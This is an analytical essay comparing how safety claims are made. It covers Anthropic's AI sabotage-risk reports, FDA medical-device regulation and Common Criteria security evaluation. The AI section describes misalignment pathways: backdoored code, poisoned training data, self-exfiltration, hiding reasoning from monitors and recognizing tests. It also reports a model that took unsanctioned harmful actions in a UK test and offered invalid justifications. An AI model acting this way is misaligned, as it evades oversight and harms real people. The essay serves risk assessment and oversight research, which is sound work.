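Anthropic first rated this risk in October 2025, as practice for reports that its safety policy might later require. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also meant the rating to apply to future models within a stated scope.

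In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", which news stories later shortened to "very low". It based this rating on its experience with earlier models and on tests that found no dangerous, coherent goals. It also argued that the model wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate those tests.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

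The August rating dropped the word "very". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that Anthropic cited the summer's cybersecurity incidents and its own greater uncertainty as reasons for the change. But he also quotes the company as saying it believes its arguments "likely still support" the older rating. Anthropic had apparently become less confident in its estimate without changing it much.

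That is a defensible reason to raise a rating, because a greater chance that the analysis is wrong means more risk, as with the unsinkable ship. But one word now covers both the limit and the confidence in it, so readers can't tell how much of the change comes from each.

Anthropic also narrowed its definition of the harm. In February, it included sabotage that a model commits "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals", and it listed innocent mistakes among the causes. The August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, as Mowshowitz points out. The rating rose from "very low" to "low" despite the narrower definition, so the change may understate how much Anthropic's view shifted.

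### Putting numbers into the sum

Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations in its models, after safeguards. It divides this total into three terms:

total risk = listed risk + unlisted risk + engineered risk

Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI introduced on purpose. The other two terms cover misalignment that nobody intended, and they differ in whether the harm comes through one of eight listed pathways.

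Anthropic's list includes a model doing poor work on safety research in general or undermining particular projects. A model could also hide backdoors in code or poison training data to help a later, misaligned model. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It could also interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

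Anthropic then splits the listed risk by the kind of misalignment behind it. Some misalignment is known. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, meaning that it appears across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction left unmitigated

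Anthropic describes these quantities in words, so the numbers below are invented. They measure harm as an increase in the chance of a global catastrophe. This fits Anthropic's February explanation that it was most concerned about sabotage that would raise this chance by, for example, half or more. An increase of half would raise a 2 percent chance to 3 percent.

| Misalignment | Probability | Harm if nothing stops it | Fraction unmitigated | Risk |
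|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1/10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Unknown and pervasive | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1/2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1/5 | 1 in 10,000 |

The listed risk comes to about 1 in 1,600. Pervasive misalignment is the least likely of the three, but it accounts for 82 percent of the total because it would do the most damage and Anthropic is least confident of stopping it. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 10 percent instead of 1 percent would get a total of about 1 in 200. Better safeguards against known misalignment would hardly affect either total.

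Suppose engineered risk adds 1 in 10,000, which brings the total to about 1 in 1,400 before unlisted harms. If Anthropic can say only that the unlisted risk is between zero and 1 in 100, the total could be as high as 1 in 93. Eliminating every listed and engineered risk would only lower that upper figure to 1 in 100. Even extensive work on the eight pathways would therefore barely lower the limit Anthropic could promise.

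Mowshowitz accepts the sum as an "accounting identity" but doubts that it is useful, since he doesn't know how anyone would add up the harm from individual computations. Under Anthropic's definition, a misaligned computation doesn't have to be observable, so scheming counts even if the model writes none of it down and its answer looks harmless.

### The claim that holds up the others

The first of Anthropic's eight claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills a model would need to get around human oversight. In tests, the models were poor at disguising their actions, acting selectively, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and reasoning without writing their thoughts down.

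Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It reasons that if its models were severely misaligned, it would have seen signs of it. That inference fails if the models can hide the signs.

If the first claim were false, hidden misalignment would be more probable in the invented numbers, and Anthropic would stop less of it. Suppose these changes together raised the listed risk tenfold, to about 1 in 160. Even a 10 percent chance that the claim is false would then nearly double the listed risk, and that possibility would account for more than half of the new total. Ten percent is compatible with Anthropic's own statement that strong covert capabilities are "unlikely".

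Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now. But he objects that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize a test and hide what it can do. Anthropic lists as limitations that its models may be better at acting covertly, and may recognize tests more often, than it believes.

The second claim, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, is easier to accept. Mowshowitz finds it reasonable only if "harm" means catastrophe, because current models cause plenty of smaller harm.

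Anthropic combines four arguments for the third claim, that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It rates such misalignment as unlikely based on its experience with earlier models, and separately based on its alignment tests. It gives a rating of "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, experiments with deliberately bad training and the training these particular models received.

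Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the initial chance of misalignment is 50 percent, and each "unlikely" argument alone would lower it to 20 percent and each "somewhat unlikely" one to 30 percent. Together, the four independent arguments would lower it to about 1 percent. But if they share a weakness, such as relying on models not to hide anything, the result could be close to the 20 percent that one of them supports alone, which would make the largest entry in the table about 20 times larger.

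One shared weakness may be that training has taught the models to do well on the alignment tests. Anthropic considers this possibility and dismisses it, but Mowshowitz does not dismiss it. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment and published the review, in which Claude raised the same concern.

Anthropic is less confident in its fourth claim, that expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but finds the arguments weak, and he questions whether context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind. A model could be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Anthropic concedes that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

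The fifth claim is that Anthropic would probably stop catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. Part of the argument is that a model would need many attempts, so monitoring would catch at least one. If the monitors catch 20 percent of attempts and a model needs ten, they will catch at least one 89 percent of the time. This assumes that the chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others. If the monitors can't recognize a particular kind of sabotage, more attempts of that kind won't make them more likely to catch one.

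Mowshowitz is skeptical for a related reason. Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehavior, so dangerous misbehavior might not stand out. He also points out that the company hadn't noticed that models in its cybersecurity tests had internet access, and asks whether it would notice sabotage.

He disagrees most sharply with the sixth claim, that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to stop catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, the company has already failed to detect it, which suggests that it badly misunderstands its models. Safeguards designed with that misunderstanding are unlikely to work well. This argument seems right, and the one-half fraction in the table may be generous.

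### Whether eight pathways are enough

Anthropic's seventh claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and that the eight pathways cover the important cases. This claim has to cover all the risk from any other pathway, so it matters more than its few pages suggest.

Mowshowitz considers the list useful but not sufficient. Anthropic knew which eight threats were on the list when it drew up its defenses, so it can't assume that its success against them is typical of how it would do against a ninth.

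He also thinks the list focuses too much on deliberate harm. He sees mostly incidental harm, including damage to the training process, in the events that led OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, and he would call that misalignment in a high-stakes setting. Anthropic could answer that the events happened at another company and fell far short of a catastrophe, so they don't refute its claim. But they are evidence about which kinds of failure to expect, and the eight pathways are the same ones Anthropic used in February.

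The eighth claim is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic argues that misalignment would be hard to insert undetected and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone could tamper with a model for a smaller purpose and get a much worse result than they intended.

This claim is also inconsistent with Anthropic's position that its arguments support "very low" for the total risk. A sum of risks can't be smaller than its largest part, so if engineered risk is "low", the total is at least "low" too. Mowshowitz noticed this, and is himself inclined to choose "medium". He still thinks a near-term catastrophe is unlikely, but he had expected stronger arguments from Anthropic, and reading the ones it published made him somewhat less confident that the risk is low.

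### What METR found

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

That doubt matters even though METR agreed with the rating. Suppose the methods produce a "low" rating 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 80 percent of the time when it is high. Someone who was 80 percent sure beforehand that the risk was low should be only about 83 percent sure after seeing a "low" rating.

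Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could check the reasoning but had to take most of the facts on trust. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto publication of their work but made no redactions.

Limited capability is a good reason to expect little harm, but it is hard to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5, one of the two main models in the August report. The tests couldn't put an upper bound on the model's capabilities because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The other main model, an internal one called Model 2, is somewhat more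 capable than Mythos 5.

A rating that depends on models being weak also won't hold for long. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz expects tipping points, since a model clever enough to see that sabotage would fail might hold back until it had a good chance of success. A long record of good behavior would then be weak evidence of how the model would behave later.

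METR had more information in November, when it reviewed the section on automated AI research. It received extensive private data as well as the private version of the report, and concluded that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February version of that section did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR could raise that possibility because the threshold is a number, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic also has a benchmark in which a model must find the root cause of past problems at the company, and it thinks a score of 85 percent would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. Critics can dispute the benchmark or the cutoff, but they know what result would count against Anthropic. The misalignment section has no comparable figure for its overall rating.

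Numbers are less useful to outsiders who can't see the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

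### How complete the claim is

The system is the clearest of the six parts a complete claim needs. Anthropic names the models, includes one it has never released, and describes the safeguards around them.

The setting is less definite. It consists of organizations in which a model has powerful access, and Anthropic acknowledged in February that it knew less about how other companies and governments used its models than about its own use of them.

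Anthropic describes the harm through the eight pathways but gives no threshold for "catastrophic". It uses the word in its ordinary sense, which is hard to avoid for unprecedented events. It would still help to know whether an AI that sabotages a year of safety research has already caused the harm, or does so only if a catastrophe follows.

The limit is the weakest part because it is only the word "low". Mowshowitz observes that nobody has strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium", which makes the conclusion "kind of vibey". It also matters whose risk the word describes. In February, Anthropic used "absolute" risk to mean the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. This industry-wide risk can be far higher than the risk from Anthropic's models alone.

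Anthropic gives no end date for the period its rating covers. The rating describes the situation on July 15, but the models continued to run afterward, and sabotage in July could contribute to a disaster years later. Anthropic also says which claims it trusts less and lists four limitations, which is more candid than giving a single percentage, but it doesn't say how likely the overall rating is to be wrong.

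### What could have refuted it

A catastrophe caused by one of these models would count heavily against the rating, but that evidence would come too late to be useful. The supporting claims are easier to refute. If testers could repeatedly get Mythos 5 to sabotage a realistic project without the monitors noticing, that would be strong evidence against the first claim. A severe failure through a ninth pathway would count against the seventh claim.

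An audit could also show that a safeguard wasn't working. In February, Anthropic counted real-time classifiers among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. It later disclosed that the classifiers had been off for a large set of contractors' chats until April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz notes that the August report also retroactively changes a February rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic revises its ratings, but it hadn't said in advance which discoveries would lead it to revise them.

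For some of the pathways, Anthropic says that it would invest in stronger safeguards if they became necessary. Mowshowitz wants it to specify when they would be necessary and what it would then do. A version of the main claim written in that spirit, again with invented numbers, might read:

> From July 15, 2026, until the next Risk Report, misaligned actions by Mythos 5 and Model 2, with current safeguards on, will add at most 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a global catastrophe. Anthropic is 90 percent confident in this limit. It will withdraw the claim if testers get either model to complete sabotage unnoticed in more than 5 of 100 attempts, or if anyone finds severe misalignment outside the eight pathways.

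Nobody could verify the first sentence by the time of the next report, but outsiders could check the conditions for withdrawal, though they would still argue about what counts as "severe". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published ten weeks after the Risk Report, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a UK government test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. It frequently gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, which could make monitoring harder. These findings don't refute the first claim, because none of this was a catastrophe and much of the reasoning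 was visible. Whether they refute the seventh depends on a definition that Anthropic would have had to write down in July.

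## How medical device makers must show safety

Anthropic chose for itself how precisely to define a catastrophe. A company that wants to sell a pacemaker in the United States has less freedom, because federal rules define what it must show, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether it has done so.

The company must provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a device meets the safety requirement if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when it is used as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also demonstrate "the absence of unreasonable risk of illness or injury". The device is effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target patients.

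This is a bounded-risk claim in which the limit depends on the benefit. If 1 in 100 patients die from the surgery to put in an implant, the benefit clearly outweighs the risk when the implant saves 20 in 100 from a fatal heart condition, but not when it only relieves mild knee pain. No single risk limit could cover both cases, so the FDA has to judge each device separately.

The manufacturer has to supply evidence that a device is safe, and the FDA may rely only on sources such as controlled trials and well-documented case histories. Isolated case reports can't show that a device is safe, but the FDA may use them to identify one whose safety is in doubt, such as a pacemaker with a single report of an exploding battery.

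### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into three classes, of which Class III is the highest. Tongue depressors are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and pacemakers in Class III. Under the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), a new kind of device also goes into Class III if the agency has too little information to place it in a lower class and the device supports life or might pose an unreasonable risk.

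| Route | Usual devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally with a clinical trial |
| 510(k) clearance | Class II | Substantial equivalence to a device already on the market |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given controls such as required tests or labels |

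Most Class I devices need no review. For 510(k) clearance, the maker compares its device with an older one, called the predicate, often using only laboratory tests. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) counted an average of 2,825 clearances and 31 premarket approvals a year from 2008 to 2017.

A clearance supports a comparative claim, much like AI developers' claims about marginal risk, and in both cases small differences can add up. If each new hip implant fails 5 percent more often than its predicate, laboratory tests may well miss the difference. After 15 such steps, the newest implant fails about twice as often as the first, even though every maker truthfully reported finding no difference.

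All predicates descend from devices that were on the market before 1976. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) reports that nobody had systematically assessed those devices individually. Congress had intended comparison with predicates as a short-term measure while the FDA classified existing devices. From 2005 to 2007, the FDA found devices with new technological features equivalent to their predicates in about 99.5 percent of the cases it decided.

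The committee concluded that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety while equivalence remained the standard, and it recommended a replacement that would combine evidence from before and after a device goes on sale. Congress has not replaced it. The committee did not claim that cleared devices were dangerous, and it saw no public-health crisis. Decades of use gave it some confidence in the older devices, but it found the data too limited for firm conclusions.

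European law also weighs benefits against risks, but adds a duty to keep reducing the risks. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires makers to reduce risks "as far as possible", up to the point where further reduction would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. If a cheap valve would halve a pump's risks, the EU rule requires the maker to add it, even if the pump's benefits already far exceed its risks. The American weighing of benefits and risks doesn't by itself require the valve. The EU rule doesn't mention cost, unlike the British rule of "as low as reasonably practicable".

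### ISO 14971 applied to an infusion pump

Makers in both markets commonly follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing medical device risks. The third edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify a level. Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips, who led the group responsible for the standard, explains the process in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. Invented numbers for an infusion pump, which delivers fluids into a patient at a controlled rate, can illustrate the process.

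The maker starts by writing down what the pump is for and how much risk is acceptable. This pump gives morphine to adults in hospitals, and trained nurses operate it. For any one cause, the maker will accept at most one death in 10 million infusions. It also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

With a morphine pump, the hazard is the morphine. A hazardous situation arises when a patient is connected to a pump running too fast, perhaps because the keypad missed a decimal point and turned 5.0 into 50. The harm is that the patient stops breathing and dies.

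The maker then estimates how severe the harm is and how likely. It can split the probability in two:

*P* = *P*<sub>1</sub> × *P*<sub>2</sub>

Here *P*<sub>1</sub> is the chance of the hazardous situation and *P*<sub>2</sub> is the chance that it leads to harm. If the keypad error reaches a patient once in every 10,000 infusions and kills 1 in 20 of those patients, *P* is 1 in 200,000. Hospitals that run two million infusions a year would average ten deaths a year, fifty times the limit.

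The maker controls the risk in the same order as in Guide 51. It first looks for an inherently safe design, such as a cartridge that holds too little morphine to kill anyone. Nurses would have to replace that cartridge often, and any delay would leave a patient in pain, so the maker chooses a protective measure instead, software that refuses any rate above a maximum for the drug. Warnings and training come last. If the software stops 99 of every 100 errors, the residual risk is 1 in 20 million, half the limit. The maker also has to check that the software creates no new danger, for example to a cancer patient who needs an unusually high dose.

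If the residual risk is still too high and the maker has no practicable way to reduce it, the maker can try to show that the pump's benefits outweigh the risk. If they don't, the maker must change the pump, restrict its use or abandon it.

The maker also has to consider all the risks together. Fifty separate causes of death, each with a probability of 1 in 20 million, would kill five patients a year even though each is within its own limit. Koopman and Widen found no explicit requirement for this step in the car industry's ISO 26262.

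After the pump goes on sale, the maker must actively collect information about its use. It might learn from hospital records that nurses skip the drug selection menu for 1 in 10 infusions, so the pump doesn't enforce a maximum rate. The software then stops only about 89 percent of the errors, and deaths from this cause rise from one every ten years to about one a year. That is more deaths than the limit allows, so the maker has to reopen the analysis and may have to change pumps already in hospitals.

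### What recalls reveal about the routes

Recalls are a rough check on how well this system works. In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011), Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined the 113 recalls from 2005 through 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Of these devices, 80 (71 percent) had come through 510(k) clearance, 21 (19 percent) had come through premarket approval, and eight were exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the approval process needed reform.

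The 71 percent is less damning than it looks because almost all new devices take the 510(k) route. In the data that Dubin and colleagues collected for 2008 to 2017, the share was 99 percent. If every device were equally likely to have a serious recall, cleared devices should account for about 99 percent of serious recalls.

Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 devices and took account of how long each had been on the market. They had expected cleared devices to do worse, but found the reverse:

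| Estimated chance within nine years | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Any recall | 12.6 percent | 32.0 percent |
| Recall in the most serious category | 0.9 percent | 5.8 percent |

Pacemakers need premarket approval and wheelchairs don't, so differences in safety between devices that took the two routes partly reflect how risky the devices are to begin with. The FDA also monitors high-risk devices more closely, which makes it more likely to find their faults. The comparison therefore doesn't show that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. To measure the effect of the review itself, researchers would have to compare similar devices that took different routes.

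Premarket approval is also less rigorous than it sounds. Dubin and colleagues cite earlier research finding that only 27 percent of the studies supporting approved cardiovascular devices were randomized. Some high-risk devices avoided premarket approval altogether. According to the systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, 13 of the 80 cleared devices in Zuckerman's study were in Class III. Trials might have revealed their risks sooner, though small trials could still have missed the faults.

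Another difficulty is that devices change after approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* covers 373 devices that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2019. Their makers later obtained 10,766 approvals for changes, called supplements, an average of about 29 per device. Devices with more supplements were more likely to be recalled. Changes may introduce faults, but faulty devices may also need more changes, and the association alone doesn't show which explanation matters more.

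### The hip implants that registries caught

Metal-on-metal hip implants, in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup, are the best-known failure of the 510(k) route. Surgeons hoped they would outlast implants with plastic parts, but the metal parts shed particles as they wore, which damaged surrounding tissue in some patients.

About 93,000 people worldwide received one of two versions of the ASR hip implant, made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The FDA had cleared the total-hip version as substantially equivalent to earlier implants. DePuy recalled both versions in August 2010, after the National Joint Registry of England and Wales found that about 12 percent of patients with one version and 13 percent with the other had needed surgery to replace the implant within five years. British guidance at the time recommended implants with a replacement rate of at most 10 percent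 after ten years. That limit has since been lowered to 5 percent.

Laboratory tests can easily miss a fault like this. The implants wore much faster when the surgeon placed the cup at a steep angle, and a simulator that holds the cup at a favorable angle won't show that.

A small clinical trial could also have missed it. If 2 percent of ordinary implants and 4 percent of faulty ones need revision within two years, a trial with 200 patients would have about four revisions with an ordinary implant and eight with a faulty one. If the FDA rejected any implant with eight or more revisions, it would wrongly reject about 5 percent of ordinary implants and still approve nearly half of the faulty ones. A registry with 5,000 patients for each implant would record about 100 revisions for the ordinary one and 200 for the faulty one, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

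A registry can show how often a device fails because it records every operation, including the successful ones. The FDA's database of adverse events mainly collects reports of problems, so fifty reports might mean that a device is dangerous or only that it is widely used. The FDA also warns that the reports may be inaccurate or incomplete.

Australia's registry flagged the ASR's high revision rate years before the worldwide recall, but patients kept receiving the implant. DePuy withdrew it in Australia in late 2009 and continued to sell it elsewhere. If all 93,000 patients fared as badly as those in the British registry, more than 11,000 needed revision surgery within five years. In 2016, the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip implants.

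### AI devices that change after approval

An advantage of AI software is that its makers can retrain it often as they collect more data. But if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker normally needs a new FDA review. A predetermined change control plan avoids some of these reviews. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original device, and the maker can then make those changes without another submission if it follows the plan.

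For example, a company that sells software for detecting strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners. Its plan could require a test on 300 new scans of stroke patients to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the software detects at least 90 percent of strokes. An update that detects 285 of the strokes would pass. One that detects 279, or 93 percent, would fail because the confidence interval extends just below 90 percent. The plan is useful as evidence because the company can't lower the threshold after seeing the result.

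Generative AI is harder to fit into such a plan. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. In August, the agency had issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which requests comments on how to regulate such devices but doesn't change any policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency received hundreds of comments by the October deadline.

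The FDA usually evaluates software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative AI, it thinks the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). It is considering an assessment loosely based on how doctors qualify. The device would first be tested on benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safety behavior. The maker would then check it on clinical cases, for instance through "shadow deployment", in which the device processes live cases without affecting anyone's care.

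The FDA may rate the risk of each function by how independently it acts and how severe the consequences of an error would be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares these to probability and severity in ISO 14971, because a more independent function gets less human oversight and so is more likely to cause harm. That is true only if the functions being compared have similar error rates. If an advisory tool is wrong in 1 in 10 cases and doctors catch 9 of every 10 errors, 1 in 100 patients gets the wrong treatment. An autonomous tool that is wrong in 1 in 1,000 cases would give the wrong treatment to a tenth as many patients, even with nobody checking it.

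The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The hip implants show that such a trade requires somebody to count both failures and successes and to have the power to stop sales quickly. Otherwise, patients bear the extra uncertainty without the protection meant to compensate for it.

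A more basic gap, according to Lenz, is that the FDA doesn't discuss how makers should derive the requirements a generative device has to meet. Without those requirements, more monitoring will produce more data, but there will be no agreed point at which the device has failed.

Many of these devices will also depend on a model from another company, which could update it at any time. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is considering a voluntary system in which model developers would give it confidential information that device makers could refer to in their applications. The FDA has also asked how device makers should detect changes to a model they don't control.

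Some generative devices are already reaching patients through a pilot program that lets companies collect real-world data without premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Much of the device system would transfer easily to AI because it doesn't depend on the product being medical. An AI developer could set its criteria for acceptable risk before testing, add up its residual risks, and look for failures after release instead of waiting for complaints. It could also agree in advance which results would block an update.

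The legal standard is harder to transfer because it starts from a device's intended use. A general-purpose chatbot has no single use, and its developer can avoid the FDA's rules by not marketing it for medical use. Yet MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models reported using them for mental health. A company that sells an AI therapist as a medical device may have to run a clinical trial, while the maker of a chatbot that people use for the same purpose doesn't. The office agent is closer to a device because its vendor can describe the work it does and the staff who use it.

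The stated intended use also determines whose benefits and risks the FDA weighs. A patient who gets a hip implant receives both the benefit and most of the risk, and can refuse the operation. If a chatbot helps a stranger make a weapon, the victims may never have used the chatbot, so showing that its benefits outweigh its risks for users would do very little to show that it is safe for everyone else.

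General-purpose AI also lacks an agreed trial endpoint, the outcome that decides whether a product worked. Revision surgery is a good endpoint for a hip implant because hospitals can count the operations and an implant that needs replacing has failed. Researchers can choose endpoints, such as completed steps in a biology laboratory, for particular AI harms. But they have no outcome that would show whether a model is safe across all its uses, and they can't wait for a catastrophe to serve as one.

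Finally, the product doesn't stay the same long enough to study. For a well-controlled trial, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a test device that is "standardized in its composition or design and performance". An AI company may replace its model before a two-year trial has finished enrolling patients. A change control plan helps with updates the developer can describe beforehand, such as support for a new scanner. It helps much less with a newly trained general-purpose model, because the developer often learns what the model can do only after training it.

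## How cybersecurity claims are tested

Security engineers usually describe an attacker and claim that their product can withstand that attacker. They rarely claim a failure rate, because past failures are a much poorer guide for software that people deliberately attack than for a product like a hip implant. Nobody is trying to make the implant fail, so records of past patients are a good guide to how it will do in future ones.

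Suppose the law firm worries that an outsider could get a client file past the office agent's outgoing-mail filter. "The filter is secure" is an absence-of-harm claim, and the vendor can't know that it's true. A narrower claim is that a competent amateur with a week, a laptop and only public information can't get a file past the filter. The firm can test this claim by hiring such an amateur to try. The claim sets a limit on the attacker's resources but not on how often harm occurs, so the firm still has to find out how many stronger attackers exist and whether they want its files.

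### A Common Criteria evaluation

The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating such claims. ISO and IEC also publish them as a standard, and the newest edition of its first part is *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

The vendor first writes a security target, a document that defines what the evaluators will examine. Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) requires this document to mark the product's boundary and list the threats. A threat consists of an attacker, something valuable and the harm the attacker does to it, such as a hacker copying a client file. The vendor then divides the work of countering these threats between the product and its surroundings, and the evaluators check only the product's share.

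The rest depends on assumptions. The filter's vendor might assume that administrators are honest, that staff don't write down their passwords, and that all outgoing files pass through the filter. Evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them, though they may object to an unrealistic one. The vendor can make assumptions only about the filter's surroundings, because otherwise it could assume that the filter works. If the office agent can also upload files to a website, the third assumption is false, and files can leak even though the evaluators made no mistake.

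Evaluators also don't judge whether the vendor chose the right threats. The Common Criteria treat the description of the security problem as "axiomatic" and warn that the usefulness of the results depends strongly on the quality of that description. An evaluation by itself therefore doesn't address harms that the description leaves out.

The vendor also chooses how closely the evaluators will examine the product. The seven evaluation assurance levels run from EAL1, which mostly involves testing the product's functions, to EAL7, which requires formal mathematical work on the design. At higher levels, evaluators need more evidence and usually imitate a stronger attacker, but the product doesn't necessarily do more. A filter with very limited security claims can reach a high level if there is enough evidence that it meets them.

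Evaluators rate each possible attack by its attack potential, which measures what an attacker would need to carry it out. They give points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment, and add them up. On a simplified scale, an attack that takes a competent person a week might score 4, and one that requires an expert, two months and restricted documents might score 16. If scores up to 9 count as "Basic", a filter meant to resist Basic attackers fails if the first attack succeeds, but not if only the second does.

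The Common Criteria evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), instructs evaluators to search public sources and the vendor's documents for possible weaknesses, then attack the product themselves in penetration tests. At the Basic level, a product can pass with flaws that only a stronger attacker could exploit, which evaluators report as "residual vulnerabilities". A buyer who expects stronger attackers should ask about those flaws.

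A score can also become outdated. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices*, guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, separates finding an attack from carrying it out, because carrying it out can become much easier once somebody publishes a script. AI can make both easier. If a model such as OpenAI's Astra does the expert's two months of work in an afternoon, the attack that scored 16 might now count as Basic, and the filter would fail a new evaluation even though its code hadn't changed.

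EU certification also defines assurance levels by the attacker's capabilities. ETSI's *Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025) explains that "substantial" assurance concerns attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" assurance concerns those with significant ones. Certification at both levels is meant to minimize "known" risks.

A certificate confirms that the evaluators followed the method and that their evidence supports their conclusions, not that the product has no flaws or suits a particular buyer. For example, a Common Criteria certificate that Italy's scheme issued for Commvault's data-management platform covers one version in one configuration and is expressly not an endorsement.

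Advertising can make it unclear what a certification covers. In March 2025, the security company Clavister announced that its "latest AI-powered software" had been certified at EAL4+, meaning level 4 with some extra requirements. Clavister (2025) later clarified that the software's AI functions were not part of the security target, so the certificate gave buyers no assurance about them.

### Proofs and their assumptions

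Cryptographers make more precise claims about attackers. A typical claim is that an attacker who can perform at most *t* steps of computation succeeds with probability at most ε (epsilon), provided that a named mathematical problem is hard. This is a bounded-risk claim. Within the cryptographer's model, it covers every attack that takes at most *t* steps, including attacks nobody has thought of, whereas testing cannot cover them all.

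The cryptographer proves the claim by showing how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves the hard problem. Suppose the firm signs its emails digitally, and an attacker who has seen *q* signatures can forge a new one with probability ε. The proof might turn this attacker into a program that solves the problem, in about the same time, with probability ε/*q*. If no program that fast can solve the problem with probability above δ, then:

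ε ≤ *q* × δ

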